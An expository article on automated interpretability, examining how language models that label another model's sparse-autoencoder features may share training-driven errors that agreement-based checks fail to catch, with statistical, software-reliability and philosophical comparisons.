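# Shared training as a source of error when one language model labels another's features

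## How language models label the features of other language models

In automated interpretability, one language model describes in plain English what the internal parts of another language model do. Researchers began using it because there are too many parts for people to examine by hand. But the two models have usually learned from much the same text, so they may group things in the same way and make the same mistakes. If they do, a third model with similar training may miss those mistakes when checking the descriptions.

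### Activations and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and the next layer computes on that list. A neuron, which is one of the numbers a layer computes, is the simplest unit to describe but a poor one. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the field, explains that a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and any one neuron is active on texts that have little to do with each other.

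Researchers therefore look for directions, meaning fixed weightings across all the numbers in the list. A feature is a direction that they treat as one unit and give one label. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a much longer list f, nearly all zeros, and then to rebuild x from it:

f = ReLU(Ex + a),  x̂ = Df + b

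ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets a and b, and penalizes both poor reconstruction and lists with too many nonzero entries. Each entry of f then measures how strongly one feature is present, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder that turns the 3,584 numbers at one layer of Gemma-2-9b, an open Google model, into 16,384 features. Typically, fewer than 1% of an autoencoder's features are active on any input.

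Training produces a number for each feature and a record of the texts on which it was active, but no name. A person or a model then has to work out what the feature represents.

### Labeling from example texts

The standard method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 labeled the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-4 wrote labels for all 307,200 neurons, but only a little over 1,000 of the labels scored 0.8 or better, where a perfect label scores 1. Despite the disappointing scores, later researchers used the procedure to label features instead of neurons.

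Suppose a feature in a subject model (the model whose internals researchers want described) is active on text about things that come later than they should, but the researchers do not yet know this. They run the subject model over a large body of text and collect the passages where the feature is most active. These describe a train running late, a flight held up by fog, and a ferry that had still not arrived at noon. The researchers mark the words on which the feature is active, show the passages to a second model, called the explainer, and ask it for the common pattern. The explainer returns the label "delays in public transport".

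A scorer, also a language model, receives the label and ten new passages and predicts which of them activate the feature. Five do: three more about late trains and planes, one about an overdue library book and one about an unpaid invoice. The scorer picks the three transport passages, misses the book and the invoice, and wrongly picks a passage about a bus timetable. It gets seven out of ten right, where guessing would get about five. The label is wrong even though the score looks respectable. If all ten passages had come from travel news, the score might have been perfect.

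Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built the open pipeline that much current work adapts. They record activations over 10 million tokens of web text and show the explainer, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, at a cost of about $200 per million features. Labels based only on the passages that activated a feature most strongly were specific but missed much of what activated it. Sampling evenly across all activation strengths could make the labels too broad to be informative.

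Studies differ more in which model tests the labels. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both writes and tests them. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a Qwen model and a Mistral model each write labels and test the other's on articles not used for labeling. Kim and colleagues collect labels from three models, one each from Meta, OpenAI and Google, and score all the labels with the Meta model. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly proposes, tests and refines hypotheses about a feature.

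The explainers come from only a few companies. In the table of studies that Feldhus and Kopf compiled, every machine-written set of labels came from a model by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Sometimes the explainer and the subject model belong to the same family, as when Llama 3.1 70B labels features of Llama 3.1 8B.

### Labeling from the activation itself

A description can also come straight from the numbers. A verbalizer is an explainer that takes the subject's activations as input, in place of example texts, and describes them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the mechanics. They take an activation v from the subject and write a prompt that contains a placeholder token and a question, for instance whether the sentiment is positive. As the verbalizer processes the prompt, they add v to its own activation h at the placeholder, after scaling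 v to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The verbalizer then completes its answer from the altered state. Karvonen and colleagues made each verbalizer by fine-tuning the subject model itself on about a million examples with known answers.

Most of what an activation encodes has no known correct description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) work around this by training two copies of the subject model together. One copy turns an activation into text, the other turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Plain copies produced nonsense, so the team first fine-tuned them on text summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. Those summaries used short paragraphs under bold topic headings, and this style persisted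 through all the later training.

By the end, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the originals. The descriptions still contain confabulations, which are fluent, specific claims that the evidence does not support. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a reader can catch this by checking the text, but that a false claim about the model's internal reasoning is much harder to verify.

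Verbalizers can label autoencoder features too. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a verbalizer a feature's direction and train it to produce the feature's existing label from Neuronpedia, a public library of such labels. They first use a model to filter out the weaker labels. With the most training data, their largest verbalizer matched the existing label for 52% of the features in a broad test sample. They note that a match does not establish that a label is correct, because the reference labels are inferred from example texts. If the Neuronpedia labels shared an error, the verbalizer would be trained to repeat it, and the test would count the repeated error as a success.

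The labeling method affects how much the explainer and the subject have in common. An explainer that works from example texts may come from another company, in which case the two models share only what their separate training had in common. A verbalizer usually starts as a copy of the subject, so it inherits all of the subject's training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an exception, a verbalizer that serves several model families through adapters.

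### What would make a label true

Researchers use at least three standards to decide whether a label is wrong. Under the input standard, a label is correct if it picks out the texts on which the feature is active. Under the output standard, it is correct if it predicts how the feature affects the text the model writes next. The concept standard, which is the most demanding, requires the label to name the grouping that the subject model itself uses.

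A label can meet one of these and fail another. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, show a feature that is active on sentences about business competition and that, when they amplify it, pushes the model toward words about war. Only the two facts together suggest what it is for, namely phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". They compared labels written from activating texts with labels written from the words a feature promotes. Each kind did better on its own side, often by wide margins, and combinations generally did best on both. (GPT-4o mini wrote the labels and also judged the output test, so that half of the result leans on a single model.)

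Paulo and colleagues found a similar case, a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of what activates it. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might be used to predict a capital letter or to count sentences, and the activating texts would look the same either way.

The gap also appears in ordinary cases. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels from the original OpenAI project and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates, and that the neurons they described had little causal effect on the concepts named. Some features may have no tidy meaning. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that a feature can steer which earlier words the model attends to without matching any recognizable word. In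 two Gemma-2 models, they classed about a quarter of features as promoting a coherent cluster of words, though that share depends on thresholds they set by hand.

The concept standard is also hard to apply, because nobody knows the correct label for a feature. On travel news, the labels "delays in public transport" and "things past their due time" predict the same activations. Features can also follow groupings that no person would choose. Kim and colleagues describe features that seem to track a concept but have arbitrary exceptions, where another feature is active instead. They describe pairs of features that split mathematical terms between them with no discernible pattern. OpenAI raised the possibility that a neuron represents a concept humans have no word for. An explainer trained on human text will label such features with the nearest concept it has, and another model with similar training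 may well accept that label.

### Why models from different companies learn from the same text

Models get most of their concepts in pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Nearly all large models share this objective. Dream-7B is an exception, a diffusion model that learns to fill in blanked-out words in any order. *DLM-Scope* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to label Dream-7B's features.

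Language models also share much of their training text. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, keeps an archive of more than 300 billion web pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to October 2023 had trained on the archive. Common Crawl lists training sets that Google, Meta, Hugging Face and others have each filtered from it.

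Datasets filtered from the same archive can contain different text. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) measured the overlap between public training sets in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. Two independently filtered Turkish sets shared 9.19 billion tokens. Among the Arabic sets, one pair shared 9.16 billion and another only 0.41 billion. These results don't show how much English training text GPT and Gemini share, because they cover only open datasets in other languages.

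Companies' disclosures do not show how much training text their models share. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reviewed the training-data summaries that EU law now requires. Most providers name Common Crawl without giving the version, and none lists the websites it crawls itself. A table of such filings in Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* shows that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all report using the same six kinds of source, but the categories are so broad that two firms could report using all of them and still have little text in common. Open models are hardly better documented. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited 41 model releases and found that two adequately disclosed the mix of languages in their training text and three the mix of subject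 areas.

Models now also learn from one another's writing. In a July 2026 snapshot of the web, Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT came out, and crawlers collect those pages along with the rest. The training of different models therefore almost certainly overlaps, but outsiders cannot measure how much it overlaps for any particular explainer model and subject model.

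### The argument in four premises

Kim and colleagues call it "self-referential" to have language models both write and grade the labels, and they warn that agreement among explainers may reflect shared biases. This concern depends on four premises, each of which needs its own support.

1. **Training overlaps.** The explainer, the subject and the scorer learned from much the same text with much the same objective. The evidence for this is good, apart from the missing measurements.
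2. **So expectations about concepts overlap.** The models hold a shared prior, meaning common expectations about which concepts are likely. Overlapping text does not guarantee this, and Kim and colleagues also report that different explainers often give contradictory labels for the same feature.
3. **So labeling errors are shared.** Where one model gives a wrong label, a similar model tends to give it or accept it too. A shared expectation can also be correct, though, and if the subject really does use the concept that the explainer expects, their similarity makes the label better.
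4. **So checks by similar models miss the errors.** Agreement between explainer and scorer is not enough for this, because researchers compare the scorer's predictions with activations that the subject really produced. A shared error gets through only where the test passages fail to expose it, as when "delays in public transport" meets nothing but travel news.

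## What makes a labeling error correlated

Two models' labeling errors are correlated when the second model produces or accepts the first model's wrong labels more often than chance would explain, given how often each model errs. Detecting this requires comparing the models across many features, because two models that are each wrong a tenth of the time will sometimes both be wrong by chance.

### Three pairs of models

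The simplest pair is two explainers, which both write labels. Their errors are correlated if, for instance, both tend to mislabel the lateness feature as "delays in public transport". This matters whenever researchers take agreement between explainers as a sign that a label is right.

A scorer doesn't write labels, so its error is to accept a wrong one. The chance level is harder to find here because some wrong labels are so nearly right that any scorer would accept them. If a scorer accepts 50% of the wrong labels from an explainer with similar training, but only 20% of equally bad labels from a very different source, the extra 30 percentage points are the correlated part of its error.

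An explainer and a subject can share an error even though the subject neither writes nor judges labels. The subject may group things in a wrong or odd way, and the explainer shares the error if it takes the same grouping for granted. For example, many quotations that circulate under Albert Einstein's name are not his. A subject that learned from the web might have a feature that is active on both the real and the false ones. An explainer with the same misconception would label the feature "quotations from Albert Einstein", and a reader would not learn that the subject has something wrong. A better-informed explainer would write "quotations popularly credited to Einstein, many of them wrongly".

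The scorer may miss the error even when the test includes the kind of passage that should expose it. Suppose it receives the label "quotations from Albert Einstein" and a new passage containing a quotation falsely attributed to him. If the scorer shares the labeler's misconception, it correctly predicts that the feature is active, and the label gains a point. A scorer without the misconception would predict no activity, which would lower the label's score.

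The Einstein label is a case of a shared blind spot. Concept projection is nearly the reverse, because the explainer is biased toward a concept that the subject does not use. The label "delays in public transport" is projection if the explainer chose it because late trains are a familiar topic, while the subject's feature covers everything overdue. Projection requires the explainer and subject to differ, but it can still produce correlated errors. Two explainers with the same biases may project the same concept onto the same feature, and a scorer with those biases may rate the label as plausible.

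### How many errors two models share

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether fixed claims are true. They give a formula for how often both models accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide:

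joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong at a rate of p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). This follows from the definition of correlation, so it needs no evidence. If each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the covariance is the joint error rate minus p₁p₂, and each standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, and rearranging gives the formula. The formula also applies to two explainers that write wrong labels.

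Take 1,000 features and two explainers that each mislabel 10% of them. The first term is then 0.01 and the square root is 0.09.

| ρ | Features both mislabel | First explainer's 100 errors that the second gets right | Features with matching labels | Share of matching labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 820 | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 46 | 54 | 892 | 5.2% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |

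The last two columns assume that when both explainers are wrong, they give the same wrong label. As their errors become more correlated, the explainers agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct. A researcher who saw two explainers agree on 892 features instead of 820 would probably feel reassured, although the matching labels are about four times as likely to be wrong.

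A correlation of 0.4 is plausible. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.56 among judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and about 0.2 in a panel of five smaller models, though both groups compared answers rather than labeling features.

The accuracy of the second model matters as much as its independence. Suppose researchers replace the second explainer with one trained very differently. ρ falls from 0.4 to 0.1, but the new explainer mislabels 30% of features, so the two explainers still share 44 errors, compared with 46 before. When error rates differ, ρ can also look moderate even though the more accurate model makes no errors that the other doesn't. If one model errs on 10% of cases and the other on 5%, ρ is only about 0.69 even when the first model makes every error the second makes.

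The formula counts every feature that both explainers label incorrectly, even when their labels differ. If one writes "delays in public transport" and the other writes "customer complaints", the disagreement shows that at least one label is wrong, and someone can recheck the feature. The contradictory labels that Kim and colleagues found can be noticed in this way. The joint error rate for written labels is therefore an upper bound on the rate of errors that go unnoticed because the labels agree. For scorers, the two rates are equal, because two scorers that both pass a wrong label have made the same mistake.

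Two explainers are much less likely to give a feature the same wrong label by chance than to both mislabel it. If every feature had 20 equally likely wrong labels, two unrelated explainers with 10% error rates would choose the same wrong one on about one feature in 2,000. Even a few exact matches would then point to a common cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports an example from essay grading, where chance matches are more likely because there are only a few grades. A model wrongly graded an essay as level 1 in 12 cases, and in 10 of them all five judges in the comparison gave level 1.

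### Why unconnected models fail on the same features

Models can fail together without copying one another. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why this happens with computer programs. Engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. The usual calculations assumed the versions would fail independently.

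Eckhardt and Lee imagine the whole population of programmers who might have taken the job. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of them whose program would fail on it. Averaged over inputs, θ gives p, the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a random input. Now pick two programs at random. Because they are separate draws, the chance that both fail on a particular input is θ(x)². Averaging this over inputs gives:

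P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The second step follows from the definition of variance. The variance is zero, and the failures are independent, if and only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the condition is picked at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

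The effect can be much larger for labels. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 features are hard, that any explainer has an even chance of mislabeling a hard one, and that no explainer mislabels the other 800. Each explainer is then wrong on 10% of features. If errors were independent, two explainers would both be wrong on 1% of features. Instead, they both mislabel a quarter of the hard ones, or 5% of all features. Var(θ) is 0.04, so setting the two formulas equal gives ρ = Var(θ)/(p(1 − p)) ≈ 0.44, even though the explainers have no connection with each other.

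Adding explainers and taking a majority vote would not help if the wrong labels coincide. The majority would be wrong on half of the hard features however large the panel is, leaving 100 wrong labels. With independent errors, a vote among three would have left 28. Bigger panels can also increase the error rate. Where 60% of explainers misread a feature, a panel of three gets it wrong 65% of the time and a panel of nine 73%. When voting does help, it helps less than it would if errors were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, it takes 17 programs to reach the failure rate that five would reach with independent failures.

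This makes it harder to argue from correlated errors to shared training. In the example, the explainers have nothing in common except that they find the same features hard. A feature may be hard for everyone because it has arbitrary exceptions, in which case a language model and a person would also tend to fail on it together. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that such difficulty partly explains why pairing models from different families hardly reduced shared errors in their tests. Shared training adds to the problem if it gives many models the same wrong expectation, so that most of them mislabel a feature that, say, a chemist would find easy.

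Explainers also tend to read the same passages, and a narrow selection, such as travel news, can lead any of them to the same wrong label. To show that shared training caused the error, a study would have to give different explainers different passages and compare them with labelers with different training.

### What happened when people and models wrote the same program

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. After passing 200 random tests, each program ran on a million more, and the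 researchers checked its answers against a 28th version that had been through several million tests.

Twenty-three of the 27 programs were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds.

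One explanation Knight and Leveson considered for the faults shared by independently written programs is that compilers and tests catch the unusual faults and leave the common ones. They did not think the specification was to blame. Discarding low-scoring labels could have a similar effect, removing the errors the scorer detects and leaving a higher proportion of errors it shares with the labeler. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models this trade-off for programs, where debugging improves reliability but may also reduce diversity.

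Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million later tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. In the most common fault, programs from several companies' models computed the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them, which isn't always the same circle.

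Overlapping training text could explain this, and Ron and colleagues list it as a confounder. But students who had learned from teachers and textbooks also failed together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of shared training from the difficulty of the geometry. It does give some support to using a second model. Correlated errors reduced the benefit of the extra programs, but a majority vote among three programs still lowered average failures from 387 to 131 per million.

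### Agreement that only looks robust

Philosophers of science call a result robust if several independent methods produce it. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, argues that robust results deserve more trust, but warns of "illusory robustness", where the methods turn out not to be independent.

His main example is group selection, which is natural selection acting on whole groups of animals. Biologists had published a dozen mathematical models of it, and almost all of them implied that it rarely matters. Some of the modelers were sympathetic to the idea, which made the agreement more impressive. Then Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could be strong. He went back to the models and found five recurring assumptions that were biologically wrong, each of which biased the results against group selection. Every model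 contained at least three of these assumptions, and five models contained all of them.

In an example from Wimsatt, several biological models agreed but shared an assumption that went unnoticed until an experiment on beetles exposed it. Wimsatt notes that even the best investigators can miss a failure of independence for a long time. Explainers also share at least one assumption, because they are usually asked to find the pattern in a set of passages, which presupposes that there is one.

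There is still no agreement on what kind of independence a second method needs. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Schupbach rejects the standard definitions based on probability and proposes one based on explanation. Harris examines the limits of that definition in *Robustness Reexamined* (2025). A useful question for labels is what else could explain the agreement. If explainers from two companies agree, shared web text remains a possible explanation. Shared expectations are a much less likely explanation when a label correctly predicts activity on passages that the expected concept would have ruled out.

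### Why agreement cannot reveal a common error

Gorbett and colleagues prove that no statistic computed from verdicts alone can show how often consistent scorers are wrong together. For example, two scorers might both accept the claim that a feature is active on texts about overdue library books and reject the claim that it is not. They are both right if the first claim is true and both wrong if it is false, but their verdicts are the same either way. To measure how often they are wrong together, researchers have to add an assumption about which claims are true. They usually assume that errors are independent, but whether they are independent is the question here.

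If two scorers both accept a pair of contradictory claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. Gorbett and colleagues give an example in which two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the shared error can be proved without knowing which claim is true. In the other four, the shared error looks the same as agreement on the true claim. Because this check relies on models contradicting themselves, it finds fewer shared errors as models become more consistent, even if they are no more accurate.

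Numerical ratings have the same problem. Suppose each rater's score is the label's true quality plus an error shared by all raters and an error specific to that rater. Averaging many scores shrinks the individual errors toward zero but leaves the shared error unchanged. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that using less correlated evaluators makes the average less variable but does not by itself remove an unobserved bias. A bias that raises every score by the same amount doesn't affect the correlation, which measures only how errors vary together.

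### What an outside reference must satisfy

Finding a common error takes a reference from outside the group. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, sets out the condition for panels of model judges. Let q be true quality, c the error the judges share, and e and u errors peculiar to each judge and each reference:

judge's score = q + c + e
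reference score = q + λc + u

The reference is clean if λ = 0, meaning its errors are unrelated to the error the judges share. If λ = 1 for every reference, they all contain the full shared error, so the data can't separate it from quality, and comparing the judges with the references would make the error look correct. Sunkavalli shows how to estimate the contamination from at least two judges and two references, but the method assumes a single shared error, and none of the real panels in the paper passed the test of that assumption.

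The reference does not have to be accurate to meet the condition. If u is large but unrelated to c, using more cases will compensate for its size. Rough labels from people with unusual training could therefore be more useful for this purpose than polished labels from another web-trained model.

The subject's activations are a good outside reference for checking an explainer and a scorer, and they expose projection if the passages are varied enough. They do not expose a mistake that the explainer shares with the subject, because the activations contain that mistake. The quotation falsely attributed to Einstein, for example, does activate the feature. Exposing the mistake would take reliable information about who said what. People are an imperfect source of that information, since the models learned the misconception from human writing.

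Knight and Leveson faced a small version of this problem. They acknowledged that they would not have noticed a fault common to all 28 programs, including the reference. They thought such a fault very unlikely, and it would only have strengthened their conclusion, because it would have meant more shared faults than they had counted. Studies that check labels against a contaminated reference will likewise tend to undercount the errors that models share.

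### Similarity has opposite effects

The more an explainer resembles the subject, the more likely the subject is to use the concept the explainer expects, so projection should become rarer. But the explainer is also more likely to have the subject's misconceptions, so shared blind spots should become more common.

Suppose that 100 of a subject's 1,000 features rest on mistaken groupings. A dissimilar explainer projects its own concepts onto 150 features and shares 20 of the subject's mistakes, which makes 170 bad labels. A similar explainer projects onto 50 and shares 60, which makes 110. If researchers test the labels on passages varied enough to catch every case of projection, but use a scorer that has the same blind spots, they would miss 60 of the similar explainer's errors and only 20 of the dissimilar one's, even though the similar explainer makes fewer errors in total.

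These numbers are invented, and either effect could be weaker. Even an exact copy of the subject could project, because an explainer that works from example passages does not inspect its own features, and a feature may follow a grouping that the model never puts into words. Different training also doesn't guarantee that an explainer has the information needed to recognize the false quotation.

The better choice of explainer also depends on what the labels are for. A similar explainer is probably better for predicting where a feature will be active. But there is reason to prefer one that learned from different sources when the goal is to find out what the subject has got wrong, even if more of its labels fail the test.

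## Whether explainers describe features in their own concepts

An explainer can project a familiar concept onto a feature even if it reads every passage carefully. Several labels usually fit the same passages, so the explainer tends to choose the one that seemed most likely beforehand.

### How expectations decide between labels

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, separates the two influences:

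P(label | passages) ∝ P(passages | label) × P(label)

The probability of a label, given the passages, is proportional to its fit times its prior. The fit is how probable the passages would be if the label were right. The prior is how probable the explainer considered the label before seeing the passages.

Suppose an explainer is choosing between two labels for the lateness feature, "delays in public transport" and "things past their due time". It starts with odds of ten to one in favor of the transport label, because people often write about late trains and seldom treat everything overdue as one topic. If the transport label is right, 90% of the activating passages should be about transport, and the rest are strays. If the broader label is right, half should be about transport. Each transport passage then multiplies the odds in favor of the transport label by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each passage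 about something else divides them by 0.5/0.1, or 5.

Of the five activating passages in the earlier example, three were about transport and two were about other overdue things. If the explainer had seen all five, its odds in favor of the transport label would be 10 × 1.8³ ÷ 5², or about 2.3 to 1, so it would still write the wrong label. An explainer with no initial preference would give the transport label only a 19% chance.

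| Passages the explainer sees | Chance of the transport label, with no initial preference | With a 10-to-1 preference |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, all from travel news | 50% | 91% |
| 3 about transport, 2 others | 19% | 70% |
| 6 about transport, 4 others | 5% | 35% |
| 12 about transport, 8 others | 0.3% | 3% |

Extra passages eventually outweigh the explainer's preference for one label, as long as the passages are varied. Both labels fit travel news equally well, so if the explainer reads only travel news, the preference remains no matter how many passages it reads.

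An explainer may be unable to formulate descriptions of some concepts. Those descriptions have a prior of zero, so their posterior is also zero, however well they fit the feature. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) draws a related distinction for verbalizers, noting that an activation may encode a concept that the verbalizer cannot put into the right words.

A prior can help an explainer. If ten out of eleven features with passages like these were about transport, the ten-to-one preference would be accurate, and an explainer without it would make more mistakes. A prior causes errors when it reflects how often people write about a concept and the subject's features don't follow those frequencies. The formula is an idealization, since an explainer does not calculate odds before it writes.

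### Why some projection is unavoidable

This problem also arises in translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist learning an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "gavagai" could also mean the attached parts of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing at one means pointing at all of them. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but only after deciding which of the speaker's words mean "same", and that decision faces the same difficulty. In Quine's view, the linguist settles on "rabbit" because the linguist's own language divides things up that way.

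Quine concluded that no fact makes one translation uniquely correct. Most disputes about labels are less extreme. Testing the lateness feature on text about an overdue library book would distinguish between its two labels, whereas no observation would distinguish a rabbit from its attached parts. Researchers can also amplify a feature and see what the subject model writes, which gives them evidence that the linguist doesn't get from watching and asking.

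Donald Davidson, who built on Quine's work, argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that an interpreter has to start by assuming that speakers are right about most things, by the interpreter's own standards. Working out what speakers mean requires assumptions about what they believe, and vice versa. An interpreter who found a speaker wrong about nearly everything would have more reason to doubt the translation than to doubt the speaker.

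The argument applies only loosely to features, because a feature is not a speaker and has no beliefs. But it suggests that an explainer with no expectations about concepts could not write any labels. It also allows for many local mistakes, because a translation can be right overall and wrong about a particular word. The assumption is a problem when the subject is wrong, as with the misattributed Einstein quotations.

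### A label that may be a projection

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, looks at the features active on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator finds himself "growing grim". The features come from an early Anthropic autoencoder trained on a single-layer model. A language model had labeled one of them as words for physical actions and states involving force or effort, which doesn't fit someone growing grim very well. Grindrod found that the passages where the feature was most active included "his knees flexed", "eyes fluttered shut" and "her nostrils flared". The feature seemed to respond to verbs that go with a body part.

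This could be concept projection. Verbs that go with body parts have no everyday name, but many of them describe physical effort, a familiar category that the explainer might have chosen because it covered most of what it saw. But Grindrod does not investigate why the label is wrong, and the explainer may just have summarized the passages badly. A human annotator had described the same feature more accurately, as verbs about the physical or the human body. For another feature active on the same word, Grindrod thinks the model's label captured more than the human one, so the example is no reason to think that people label better in general.

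### Experiments with invented people

With ordinary features, nobody knows for certain which concept the subject uses. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by teaching a subject facts about 72 invented people. They gave each person a country and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They then used language models to turn the profiles into about 36,000 biographies and interviews, and trained the subject, Llama 3.1 8B, on these.

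The profiles came in three versions. In the stereotyped version, the details match the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes Argentine barbecue and skiing. In the fictional version, the names and details are all made up, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

After training, the subject read a sentence containing only a name, such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz". The team passed its activations to a verbalizer, a copy of the same model that had learned to answer questions about activations but had never seen the profiles. The verbalizer had to name the person's country and favorites. The last column below shows results for the subject trained on shuffled profiles, but with an answer counted as correct if it matches the stereotype.

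| Attribute | Stereotyped | Shuffled | Fictional | Shuffled subject, answers matching the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 72% | 3% | 0% | 94% |
| Food | 19% | 3% | 0% | 17% |
| Drink | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Music genre | 33% | 6% | 0% | 49% |
| Sport | 29% | 8% | 0% | 36% |
| Board game | 42% | 1% | 0% | 42% |

The subject model had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, but the verbalizer, reading the subject's activations, typically answered Pakistan. For every attribute, the verbalizer's answers matched the stereotype more often than they matched what the subject had learned.

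The verbalizer probably recovers the name from the activations and then answers from its own associations with that name. Li and colleagues showed that the first step is easy by training a model that used the activations of all the input's tokens to reconstruct the input almost word for word. They also tested a set of factual questions, about currencies, athletes and similar topics, that earlier studies had used to evaluate verbalizers. Llama averaged 64% when given only the text, without activations, the same as the trained verbalizer. High scores on such questions therefore don't show that a verbalizer has extracted anything from the subject model beyond its input.

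The wording of the question can also change the answer. The verbalizer received activations from a passage about a New Zealand coin. When the prompt stated that the currency must be the shekel, it answered that it was. When a more tentative prompt suggested the forint, it corrected the suggestion and named the New Zealand dollar.

### How much the subject's activations contained

The scores might be low because the activations hardly contained the facts. The subject had learned the fictional profiles, since it could supply 50% to 92% of the details, depending on the attribute, when prompted with sentences like those in its training. But it might not retrieve someone's favorite food just from reading their name. In a later experiment with 200 fictional people, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts each detail directly from an activation. The probe was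 right only 18% to 38% of the time, while guessing would have scored about 10%, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. The probe had only 160 people to learn from, so it may have missed some of the information in the activations, but its results give little reason to expect that even a perfectly faithful verbalizer would score highly.

The stereotyped answers are harder to excuse, because a verbalizer that found nothing in the activations about Mohammad Aziz's country could have said so. This one answered with the country his name suggested. Bayes' rule predicts such an answer when the evidence is weak, and the experiment does not show that a verbalizer would override clear evidence in the activations. Oddly, answers matched the stereotype 94% of the time for the subject trained on shuffled profiles but only 72% for the subject trained on the stereotypes themselves. A verbalizer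 relying only on the name should match the stereotype equally often for both, so the subject's training must have affected the verbalizer's answers, perhaps by making names easier to recover.

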